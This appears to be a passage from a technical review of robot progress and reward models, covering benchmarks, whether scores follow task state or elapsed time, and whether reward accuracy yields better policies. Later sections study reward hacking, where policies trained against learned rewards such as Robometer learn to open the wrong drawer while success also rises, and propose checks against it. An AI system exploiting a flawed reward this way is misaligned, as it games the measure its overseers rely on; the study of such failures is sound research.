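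GRP's perfect classification should be treated with some caution because the method builds its graph using the recorded outcome of each attempt. Successful endings connect directly to the goal, whereas failed ones connect to it only through a similar state in another recording. If the graph included the tested episodes, their outcomes helped determine their scores. The deviation windows are a fairer test because they all come from successful episodes, so the outcome doesn't reveal where the robot went wrong.

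Another weakness is that all 100 windows contain a deviation, so the test doesn't penalize a model whose scores also fall when the robot is working normally. If δ were small, random scores would fall in nearly half of the windows, about the same as SARM's 0.48. This helps explain how Robometer can detect 69% of deviations here when its falling F1, which also counts false alarms, was only 0.214 in the survey by Liang and colleagues. Adding 100 windows of normal progress, of similar length and from similar points in the attempt, would fix this and require two more timestamps per window.

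## Whether scores follow the state of the task or elapsed time

The falling F1 of 0.214 comes from RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026. It tests 27 models and prompting methods on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. It is meant to separate what a robot has achieved from what usually accompanies it, such as purposeful movement and elapsed time.

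The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standardised tasks with five kinds of one- and two-armed robot. The failures happened as the policies ran, unlike RoboValue's staged ones, but they all reflect one platform's way of running trials. The benchmark has fewer separate attempts than videos, because each camera view counts as a separate video, and so does each version of an attempt with a narrower instruction. There must be fewer than 219 separate attempts, since 73 make up more than a third of all attempts.

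### From conditions and events to a curve

To label the videos, Liang and colleagues first listed each task's required objects and destinations, along with any repetitions or fixed order. Each requirement has a rule for when it keeps or loses credit. The requirement that a cup stay on a shelf loses its credit if the cup falls off, but a button press keeps its credit after the arm moves away.

Annotators then went through each attempt frame by frame and marked completions, failed tries, losses and recoveries. Models proposed many of these events, and the annotators accepted or rejected each proposal and added events the models had missed. Finally, a program applied the credit rules to the events to produce a score over time.

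Suppose a robot has to put a blue cup and a red cup on a shelf. It puts the blue cup on the shelf at 10 seconds, drops the red cup at 18, and knocks the blue cup off the shelf at 25. The task-state score reaches 0.5 at 10 seconds, rises while the robot carries the red cup, returns to 0.5 at the drop, and falls to 0 at 25 seconds. A tally of completed actions would stay at 0.5 after the first cup. In a real example, a robot returning books to a shelf swept the shelf off the table, and the attempt ended with a task-state score of 0 and a tally of 0.25.

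The temporary rise for the red cup is a weakness in the labels. The program gives credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. Of the 1,702 falls in the main test, 863 (51%) come at the end of a failed attempt, and another 704 (41%) follow a drop or a failed release. If a gripper closes on air, the reference curve can rise and fall even though no requirement was met, while the rule in *Event2Reward* would count nothing as lost. A model whose score stayed level could reasonably be said to follow the task state, but the benchmark would mark it wrong on both the rise and the fall.

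Annotators also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. They found the evidence sufficient in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28. The progress label comes from the views that show the outcome, so the task state can be known even when a particular video doesn't show it.

### Four contrasts

Liang and colleagues sort the difficult cases into four suites. In each suite, they compare an attempt or view that justifies credit with a similar-looking one that doesn't.

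| Contrast | Justifies credit | Looks similar | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | A robot wipes away a stain | It makes the same motion with an empty gripper | A lower score |
| Broken constraint | An item goes into the right basket | The item goes into the wrong basket | A lower score |
| Achievement later lost | Books stay on their shelf | The robot knocks the shelf over afterwards | A fall at that moment |
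| Hidden evidence | The front camera shows an object going into a drawer | The wrist camera shows only the drawer front | Less certainty, or no answer |

The correct response is an ordering or a refusal to judge, never a particular number.

These cases, except for hidden evidence, are rare in ordinary recordings, and Liang and colleagues deliberately collected more of them. Error rates on the suites therefore don't predict how often a model would make mistakes in everyday use. Even with these additions, only 54 of the 1,702 falls follow a placement at the wrong destination, and 15 follow an action that didn't have its intended effect. Another 66 follow the loss of something the robot had achieved, but these come from just seven attempts.

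### What trivial rules would score

The main test checks whether a model gets the direction of progress right from one second to the next, a method adapted from RoboPulse++ in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*. It has 17,381 one-second transitions. The true score rises in 90.2% of them and falls in 9.8%. A model gets no credit for predicting no change. Like RoboPulse, the test leaves out transitions in which the true score stays level, so it doesn't cover stalls.

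Because rises are so common, a rule that ignores the video and always answers "rising" can score well. Suppose 900 of 1,000 transitions rise. The rule's precision for rises is 0.9 and its recall is 1, so its rising F1 is 1.8/1.9, or 0.947. Its falling F1 is zero, but this is visible only if falls are reported separately. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is about 0.47. On RRM-Bench-1K the rule gets a macro-F1 of 0.474, which beats nine of the 18 specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera. Its accuracy is 0.902, compared with 0.865 for the best model in the study.

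A model that always answered "falling" would have a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, for a falling F1 of about 0.18. Five of the 18 specialised models score lower than this, and the best of the 18 reaches only 0.272. F1 heavily penalises models that rarely predict a fall, but these results are still weak.

Liang and colleagues also include a clock, which outputs the share of the recording that has elapsed. It has a perfect VOC of 1.000 on successful attempts. Its falling F1 is zero because its output never decreases. Its Kendall's tau, which compares final scores with true completion, is also zero because every attempt ends with the same score.

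### High VOC, few falls detected

Learned models show a milder version of the clock's pattern. The table gives single-camera results for several of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general-purpose VLMs that received all the frames in order.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's tau | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
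| PRIMO-R1 7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.135 | 0.181 | 0.154 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the specialised models and the lowest falling F1. VLAC-Cut, which Zhai and colleagues trained on signed progress labels for recordings with failures and recoveries, has a lower VOC but the highest falling F1 of the specialised models. The rank correlation between VOC and falling F1 is 0.38 across the 18 specialised models and 0.71 across the seven general-purpose VLMs. Someone choosing between two specialised models by VOC would pick the one with the lower falling F1 in 52 of the 153 possible pairs, or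 about a third.

Some of the low scores reflect how the models work or how the study ran them. RoboReward was trained to grade whole attempts, so Liang and colleagues obtained a curve by having it grade 16 progressively longer stretches of each video. The grade didn't change in 73% of transitions from one stretch to the next. Robometer scored eight frames spread over each video, and linear interpolation filled the gaps. That is about one score every two seconds in a 15-second video, but one every 16 seconds in the longest videos, which run nearly two minutes. Sampling that sparse could easily miss a drop and a quick recovery.

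RynnValue predicts the seconds remaining, which can legitimately change differently from the task state. Robo-Dopamine is designed for three camera views and a goal image, but in the single-camera test it received the same view three times and a blank goal image. The scoring also uses no smoothing and no timing tolerance near the start of an event, so some of the "missed" falls may have been detected slightly late.

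These reasons don't explain all the errors. Most of the specialised models predict falls in progress too often. Fifteen of the 18 predict a fall on between 14% and 44% of transitions, although progress falls on only 9.8% of them. The median model predicts a fall on a quarter of the transitions where the robot is advancing. A policy trained on such a score would often lose reward for making progress.

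To test the influence of elapsed time more directly, Liang and colleagues took 131 attempts in which progress fell at some point or the task ended unfinished. They calculated how closely each model's scores followed elapsed time and how closely they followed the state of the task. For 17 of the 27 models and methods, the scores followed elapsed time more closely in most attempts. Robometer's scores did so in 75% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 39%.

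The differences are small, though, with a median gap between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every model. Time and task state rise together for much of even a failed attempt, so a high correlation with elapsed time doesn't prove that a model's scores depend on it. An experiment that changes only the timing would be stronger evidence. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, did this with a robot policy that stores past frames, not a reward model. Adding two five-second pauses that changed nothing but the timing cut the policy's successes on a repeated pick-and-place task from 47 to 16 out of 50, mostly because it stopped too early.

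Final scores are more reliable than the curves. The benchmark has 28 tasks in which attempts ended with different amounts completed. Picking the attempt with the highest final score found the most complete one in 85% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest, all were complete successes. RoboReward's top tenth was 93% successes, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward therefore filters recordings well, even though it misses nearly every fall.

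Failed attempts can also score as high as successes. In 34 failed attempts, the robot either moved without effect or broke a constraint. VLAC-Cut gave half of these a final score at least as high as the median for complete successes at the same task, compared with 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer. VLAC-Cut's advantage in detecting falls evidently doesn't carry over to judging the outcome.

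RRM-Bench-1K also provides a partly independent comparison of TOPReward and Robometer, whose developers had each found their own model better. On this benchmark, Robometer's VOC is 0.832 and TOPReward's is 0.379, close to the 0.40 that Robometer's developers reported for TOPReward. But Liang and colleagues ran TOPReward with the Robometer team's code, so the agreement between the two TOPReward results doesn't rule out a problem in that code. TOPReward also picked the most complete attempt in 38% of tasks, which is below chance. This may be because TOPReward rescales its scores so that even a failed attempt reaches 1 at some point.

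### Why wrong placements are harder than drops

Dropping a cup looks like a mistake whatever the instruction, but placing an item neatly in the wrong basket can be recognised as a mistake only from the instruction. In one recording of a wrong-basket placement, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion. Several specialised models' scores dipped when the robot let go but then rose again, and only VLAC-Cut's ended near zero.

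Liang and colleagues measure the difference by comparing how often a model detects a particular kind of fall with how often it predicts a fall anywhere. A model that predicted "falling" at random on 30% of transitions would detect 30% of both drops and wrong placements, so only a detection rate above the model's overall rate suggests that it recognised the event.

Every general-purpose VLM detected drops and failed releases at 10 to 36 percentage points above this rate, but none detected wrong placements at more than 4 points above it. VLMs that saw the whole sequence detected at most 6% of wrong placements. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model did better, at 19 points above their own rates, but no specialised model detected more than half of the wrong placements. Robometer may have benefited from training on pairs in which one video belonged to a different instruction.

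There are few cases, and the credit rule affects them too. The reference curve can rise while the robot carries the item towards the wrong basket, then fall when the robot lets go. A model that detected the wrong destination from the start would give no credit for the carrying, so its score would not fall at the release. However, the final scores support the same conclusion regardless of when the fall occurs, since several models scored these failures as highly as a success.

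Losing something already achieved was easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% of these cases, 40 percentage points above its general rate, while VLAC-Cut detected 15% and RoboReward none. When the bookshelf fell, scores from five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted dropped almost to zero, but scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than before. These figures come from only seven attempts, so the ranking of models could easily change.

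### Two frames or the whole video

The same VLM makes different errors depending on how it is queried. In what Liang and colleagues call a pair query, the VLM receives two frames one second apart and must label the later one as closer to or further from completing the task, with no option for "no change". In a sequence query, it receives all the frames in order and assigns each a percentage, and the difference between neighbouring percentages gives the direction.

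| Model | Query | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Pair | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sequence | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pair | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Pair | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.621 |
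| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sequence | 0.688 | 0.196 | 0.305 | 0.564 |

For all seven VLMs, precision was higher and recall lower with the sequence query than with the pair query. With the pair query, GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 600 of the 1,702 falls and raised about 1,250 false alarms. With the sequence query, it detected about 415 and raised about 150 false alarms. A pair query picks up small local changes, including meaningless ones, whereas percentages for a whole video tend to smooth such changes out.

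GPT-6.1 Sol has a higher falling F1 with the sequence query but a lower Macro-F1, because it often gave neighbouring frames the same percentage and each unchanged score counts as a missed rise. The sequence query is clearly better here if the main aim is to find setbacks in finished recordings. It would be less suitable for a live alarm, because the VLM sees how the attempt ends before it scores the earlier frames.

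Changing the query can affect Macro-F1 more than changing the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.528 with shuffled frames (GVL's method), 0.564 with ordered frames and 0.621 with the pair query. Using a larger model from the same family changed Macro-F1 by at most 0.027.

### When the camera doesn't show the outcome

For 347 videos with partial or insufficient evidence, the benchmark also includes a clear view of the same attempt. Since the robot's actions and the reference scores are the same in both, any difference in accuracy comes from the camera view. The poorer view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 models, by as much as 0.129. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which couldn't see inside the drawer.

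A low score would also be wrong there, because not seeing a success doesn't mean the task failed. A score of 0.04 would wrongly exclude this recording from a training set, and requesting another camera view would avoid that.

Twenty-two videos show nothing relevant to the task. With pair queries, six of the seven VLMs answered "rising" on 55% to 99% of the transitions in these videos. Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the interfaces they tested provides a way to report insufficient evidence. But the pair prompt allows only "closer" or "further", so these answers don't show that the VLMs can't recognise a useless view. With sequence queries, which allow equal scores, the same VLMs kept their scores nearly constant, which is arguably the best available response, although the test counts it as an error. Adding a "cannot tell" option to the prompt would be an easy way to find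 out how well they recognise such views.

More cameras help if the model can combine them. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, adding the extra views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's falling F1 with pair queries from 0.348 to 0.514, a larger improvement than any change of query produced. Robo-Dopamine's Macro-F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on three-camera videos, partly because the model was designed for that input. Changing which view came first altered the predicted directions of all seven multi-camera models that Liang and colleagues checked, and it did so more than rerunning the same input did.

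### Supplying the missing context

Even a perfect view of the current scene may not show how far a task has progressed. If a robot has to press a button eight times, the scene looks the same after the second press as after the sixth. A model that receives only the current frame must give both moments the same score. Their true progress is 0.25 and 0.75, so any score has an average error of at least 0.25 over the two. Models that also receive earlier frames can avoid this, but only if they identify which part of the history matters.

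In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 24 such tasks, with 120 episodes and 552 hand-marked steps. Some tasks depend on something no longer visible, such as which mat a block came from. Others have steps in a fixed order or repeat an action. Five progress models first scored each episode using the full instruction. They then scored each step separately, using an instruction for that step that included the missing facts. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale of 0 to 100.

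| Model | Full instruction | Step instruction, true starting point | Step instruction, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 17.95 | 4.18 | 16.70 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.59 | 3.43 | 4.66 |
| Robometer | 25.42 | 4.91 | 11.39 |
| TOPReward | 30.95 | 6.70 | 9.42 |
| VLAC | 24.43 | 4.50 | 17.13 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can estimate progress well once they have the right context, which cuts their errors by 77% to 82%. But in the middle column, that context includes much of the answer. An average episode has 4.6 steps, so each step covers about 22 points. If progress rises evenly within each step, always guessing the step's midpoint without watching the video would give an average error of about 5.4 points, which is in the same range as the five models' errors. The last column is a better test because each step starts from the model's previous estimate,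 although people still marked where the steps begin and end. The improvement there ranges from 7% for ProgressLM to 70% for Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward.

ProgressCompass is a system that finds the steps without a person's help, using Robometer unchanged. A VLM first divides the task into steps and describes the current one, including the visible change that should mark its completion. Robometer scores only the frames since that step began. When its score suggests that the step is finished, a second VLM compares frames from the start, middle and apparent end with the expected change. If it accepts, a text-only controller moves on to the next step. With K steps, overall progress is

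((k − 1) + p)/K,

where k is the current step and p is Robometer's score within it. Halfway through the third of four steps, this gives 2.5/4, or 0.625.

The system reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3. This is much stronger evidence for the value of context than the hand-marked test, because the system had to find the steps itself. When the second VLM no longer received a description of the change it should check for, the average error at the end of each step doubled from 8.6 to 17.2, and the number of episodes stuck on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40. Zhang and colleagues also report that rank correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.93, but they measure correlation with time, so a score that only tracked elapsed time would get 1.00.

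Fifteen edited examples test what happens when the video and instruction don't match. For videos cut off early, the average error was 7.3 for ProgressCompass, 32.7 for Robometer and 50.3 for TOPReward. For videos paired with an unrelated instruction, ProgressCompass correctly stayed at zero. These results suggest that ProgressCompass does more than track time, since a score based only on elapsed time would reach 100 in both cases. But none of the three kinds of edit makes the robot undo its own work. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ProgressCompass never reopens a step it has accepted. If a robot shelved a book and later knocked it to the floor, the score would still count the book as shelved, unless the second VLM also rechecked earlier steps.

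## What robustness on failed attempts shows about value estimation and policy learning

Developers usually want a progress model for training a policy. Good results on failed attempts support that use only if a model that matches human labels also estimates value well, and if better value estimates lead to better policies.

### From human labels to value

Suppose a robot can grasp the blue cup by its body or by its rim. Either grasp completes the same quarter of the task, so an annotator labels both 0.25. But the robot's policy shelves the cup 95% of the time after a body grasp and 40% of the time after a rim grasp. If success earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the two states have values of 0.95 and 0.40. A model that matches the human labels perfectly would score both grasps equally, giving the policy no signal favoring the body grasp.

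Value also changes as the policy learns. The robot may learn to carry a cup by the rim without dropping it, and the second value might rise to 0.90, while the progress label of 0.25 remains correct. A progress model is therefore easier to reuse with other policies, but no fixed set of progress labels can give the value for all of them.

Value and progress often rise together. If a task has four stages and the policy completes each one 90% of the time, its value rises from 0.66 at the start to 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and finally 1. A progress score that rises by a quarter per stage puts these states in the same order. The two orders can differ when the policy is much worse at some stages than others, or when a completed stage leaves the object in a bad position for the next one.

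Measuring value directly takes repeated tries from the same state. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a robot policy built on a video-prediction model, with a value output trained this way. At selected moments in an attempt, the system runs several extra continuations and uses their average discounted return as the training target. Only success at the end earns a reward. If seven of ten continuations from a fallen cup succeed, the estimated success rate is 0.7 with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or 0.14. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take 84 continuations. On a real robot, someone would have to put the cup back in the same place each time, whereas a person can label progress from a single recording of the drop.

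Progress labels are therefore an attractive substitute. *VICTR* (2026), a method for improving a policy with example demonstrations, uses an existing model, Robo-Dopamine, to supply training targets for its value estimator. It chose Robo-Dopamine because that model agreed best with hand-annotated progress curves, as measured by Pearson's correlation and a version of Kendall's tau. In these curves, reaching the k-th of n milestones sets progress to k/n, with a 2.5-second ramp to avoid a sudden jump. This is a sensible way to choose a progress model, but neither the curves nor the correlations depend on how often the policy goes on to succeed.

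A test that would take less work than repeated continuations is to group moments from many attempts by the model's estimate. If the model is a good value estimator, about 70% of the moments it scores at 0.7 should come from attempts that end in success, ignoring discounting. The attempts must come from the policy in question, and the test must be repeated as that policy changes.

### RoboReward's test in simulation

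Lee and colleagues tested how reward accuracy relates to policy quality in Robomimic, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. They started with a diffusion policy, which gradually turns random noise into actions. They then improved it with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the policy network unchanged and learns which starting noise leads to high-reward actions.

Researchers compared versions of a reward model saved at several points in its training, along with the untrained base model. They measured each version's mean absolute error on held-out simulated attempts, then used each version to train policies on three tasks until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. In a straight-line fit, accuracy would account for about 69% of the variation in performance.

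This is good evidence that a poor reward model can hold back a policy, but weaker evidence about how to choose between two good ones. The versions differed mainly in how long the same model had trained, so its abilities to recognise success, grade partial attempts and follow the instruction probably improved together, and the correlation can't show which of these mattered. The simulator also supplied the correct grades, and the reward model learned from attempts in the same suite that the policies practised in. The result may therefore not carry over to a reward model judged by its average error across 14 types of real robot.

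A policy trained on the simulator's true yes-or-no success signal did well, but a learned version of that signal worked much worse than a learned progress reward. Lee and colleagues conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success reward.

### Two real tasks, 20 trials each

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a WidowX arm for two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Training lasted 6,000 steps per setting. Each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so each policy made at least 86 attempts. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the number of trials.

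| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% (1–24%) | 10% (3–30%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% (3–30%) | 45% (26–66%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% (30–70%) | 80% (58–92%) |
| Human | 75% (53–89%) | 90% (70–97%) |

RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is too large to be luck in the trials. Its lead over Gemini is less certain, with p-values from Fisher's exact test of about 0.01 for the monkey task and just under 0.05 for the drawer task. On either task, 20 trials are too few to show whether human rewards are better than RoboReward's or only equally good. Lee and colleagues' claim that RoboReward closes much of the gap to human rewards is plausible, but the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain.

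These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, so a second policy trained on the same rewards could end up noticeably better or worse. The comparison with people mixes who gave the reward with how it was scored, because the human gave a reward only for success while the models gave grades from 1 to 5.

The model with the lower error on RoboRewardBench trained the better policies, which Lee and colleagues present as further support for their simulation result. But the experiment compared only two models, so the rankings would agree half the time even if they were unrelated. It also counts successes without distinguishing between kinds of failure, so it can't show whether a policy became more likely to handle the wrong object.

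### Gains from mixed-quality data

Wang and colleagues report that World Value Models (WVM) improved policies in both simulated and real manipulation, using several methods of turning the scores into a policy. This consistency is encouraging, because a gain with only one method might depend on a quirk of that method. But WVM differs from earlier models in both its world-model backbone and its training on stalled and reversed clips, so an improvement from the complete model doesn't show how much either contributed. Because those clips are edited demonstrations, even a gain traced to them would be little evidence about the benefit of recorded failures.

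HELP, the system in which two people supervise twelve robots, uses failed and partial attempts more directly. Its model, VLAC-Cut, divides the robots' own attempts into segments where the robot advances the task, stands idle, heads toward failure or recovers from a mistake. HELP adds the useful segments to the human corrections for the next round of training. Zhai and colleagues argue that imitating whole attempts would teach the policy avoidable mistakes, while discarding every flawed attempt would lose the recoveries. On four real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts and completed work at 1.7 to 4.2 times the base policy's rate.

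Much of that improvement could have come from the human corrections, so Zhai and colleagues compared policies trained on corrections alone with policies trained on the same amount of correction plus VLAC-Cut's segments. Adding the segments multiplied the gain in success rate by 1.5 to 3.0 and the gain in throughput by 1.20 to 3.43. For example, if corrections alone raised success by 5 percentage points, a ratio of 3 would mean a rise of 15 points. A ratio can also be large because the gain from corrections alone was small.

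This comparison shows the combined benefit of selecting segments and having more data. Training another policy on the same amount of randomly chosen robot data would separate the two effects. If that policy did equally well, selecting segments with VLAC-Cut would have contributed little. This is worth checking because VLAC-Cut detected only about a quarter of the decreases in progress on RRM-Bench-1K, although its accuracy on HELP's own tasks may be higher.

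Neither WVM's policy gains nor HELP's matched comparison isolates the benefit of adding non-expert data to the reward model's training set. Researchers would need to train two reward models that differ only in whether their training data includes failed attempts, and then train policies with each, to measure that benefit. The RoboReward ablation includes such a pair of reward models, but Lee and colleagues report only their grading errors.

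A policy can also improve without any use of the falls in a score. In *PhysVAM* (2026), which concerns the handling of moving objects, a frozen value model scores recorded attempts every eight frames. The system uses the change in score, ΔV, to weight nearby actions in training:

w = min(4, 1 + max(ΔV, 0)/m),

where m is the average of the positive changes. An average advance gets a weight of 2. A stall and a dropped object both get a weight of 1. This weighting raised average success from 58.83% to 61.50%, but the policy would have received exactly the same weights if the model had output no change at every drop. The gain of 2.67 points is thus no evidence that the model recognises setbacks.

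### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

A reward model can pass the usual accuracy test and raise a policy's success rate while also teaching the policy a mistake. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training policies against frozen reward models and measuring the outcomes from the simulator's record of where every object was. In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls out the upper drawer and doesn't open the middle one far enough.

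The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the average changes after training, in percentage points, on 512 test scenes.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five training runs with Robometer raised both success and wrong-object failures, so someone who tracked only success would have seen a useful improvement. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true completion signal did, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13.

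The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. Policies trained on Robometer's reward succeeded in 17.5% of trials, compared with 10.8% for the starting policy, but wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the true signal succeeded in 20.0% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%.

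Robometer looked accurate beforehand. Its ROC-AUC for successes against all failures was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two kinds of comparison:

A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N,

where A_W is the AUC against wrong-object failures, A_N is the AUC against other failures, and λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here λ is 14.1/82.8, or 0.17, which implies an A_N of about 0.91. Most failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer easily gave those low scores.

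These easy failures also explain why training increased the wrong behaviour. Suppose the algorithm maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The optimal policy then gives each attempt a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, any outcome with an above-average reward becomes more common.

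Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average for its kind and β were 0.5, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 30% and that of wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the share of other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures would become more common even though successes score highest, because the other failures score much lower.

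Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation on a stacking task with a target cube and a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Because the prediction came first, this result is much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

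The result is consistent with the RoboReward study, since success rose in both, but it shows that success is an incomplete measure of what a policy learns from a reward. The evidence is still narrow, with full training of the policy network on two simulated tasks and hardware trials on only the drawer. Other tasks may offer fewer opportunities to do the right action with the wrong object. However, the problem evidently persisted even though both reward models had training data meant to teach them about mismatched instructions.

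### Why a fixed test set falls behind the policy

A test set records what earlier policies and operators did, but training changes the mix of failures a policy produces. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures rose from 17% of failures at the start to about 34% after training with Robometer. If the reward model's accuracy against each kind of failure stayed the same, its overall AUC on the policy's new attempts would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78, even though the model is frozen.

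Training can also expose reward model errors that a small test set misses. Suppose a reward model gives full reward to a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. A test set of 200 attempts has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. One of the drawer training runs used 5,040 attempts, so it would encounter the failure about five times on average. Each time, the reward would encourage the policy to repeat the failure.

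The policy may produce behaviour that its starting version never showed. Adding more old attempts would make a test set more varied, but it can't guarantee that the set includes this new behaviour, because the behaviour depends partly on which reward model the developers chose to optimise. Luo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Fluri and colleagues on the general problem that a reward model with low prediction error need not lead to a good policy after optimisation.

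Luo and colleagues propose testing a candidate reward on attempts by the policy that developers intend to train. They run the starting policy, label its successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score the attempts with the reward. If wrong-object attempts score above the attempts they can replace, training will probably make them more common. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In another set of drawer experiments, the later change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their score and the average score, but 0.10 with the AUC between successes and wrong-object failures.

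The check still requires someone to name the kind of failure in advance and the starting policy to produce it at least occasionally. It would not flag a new trick that appears partway through training. Repeating the check on the policy's latest attempts would help, as would the rounds of relabelling that Cabi and colleagues used to correct their reward model.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they reset objects that the instruction doesn't mention to their starting positions, re-render the video, and score the new frames with Robometer, so opening the upper drawer adds no reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Video from a physical robot is harder to edit this way, but policies trained with this method in simulation kept the benefit on the real arm.

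### What filtering, monitoring and reward shaping require

Filtering whole attempts only requires ranking them correctly, so RoboReward could do it well on RRM-Bench-1K despite missing nearly every fall. A filter that cuts attempts into segments, as HELP does, needs more accurate timing.

Repeatedly filtering a policy's attempts and training on those that pass can optimise the policy for whatever the filter accepts. *Robo ValueRL*, a collection of models for training robot policies, uses value estimates to select a policy's attempts and then trains a small correction to the policy on them. If such a filter accepts smooth deliveries of the wrong cup, the next policy may make more of them, which the filter may also accept. Having a person check the selected recordings in each round would catch this sooner than tracking the success rate.

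A score that becomes correct only at the end of an attempt can be too late for monitoring. In *MV-WAM* (2026), a robot observes the result after each short sequence of actions and either continues or makes a new plan. A monitor could trigger a new plan when progress falls well below its earlier peak. If the robot drops a cup at seven seconds but the score doesn't fall until twelve, the empty arm may already have reached the shelf. A score that falls when nothing has gone wrong is also a problem, because each false alarm interrupts useful work.

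Deciding whether to interrupt also requires a forecast of whether this particular policy will recover, which a progress score doesn't give. SAFE, a failure monitor in the survey by Liang and colleagues, reads the policy's internal features and raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold set on successful attempts. Using those features makes the forecast specific to the policy, but Liang and colleagues note that monitors of this kind have to be refitted for each policy.

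Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide a policy towards a distant goal. The safest version uses a progress score Φ only through its change from one state to the next:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where r is the true reward for the task. If Φ is the same at the end of every attempt, this addition doesn't change which policy is best. Errors in Φ can make learning much slower, but a robot gains nothing overall by going round in a circle. The protection depends on having a correct r. When a learned model also decides whether the task succeeded, its mistakes can change the goal itself.

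It also depends on gains and losses cancelling. Suppose a model that estimates changes gives the robot 0.3 for grasping a cup but no penalty for dropping it. Ten grasps and drops earn 3.0, more than the 1 earned by delivering the cup once. The model needs to detect every drop. It also needs to rank delivering the correct cup above delivering the wrong one, and keep doing both after thousands of practice attempts have changed the policy's behaviour.

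Robometer's published method for reinforcement learning combines its progress score with a penalty for every step to discourage the robot from waiting. It ends an attempt when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. On attempts from the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that predictions exceeded this threshold for 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. In three policies trained with this method, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points and the success rate rose by 5.7 points.
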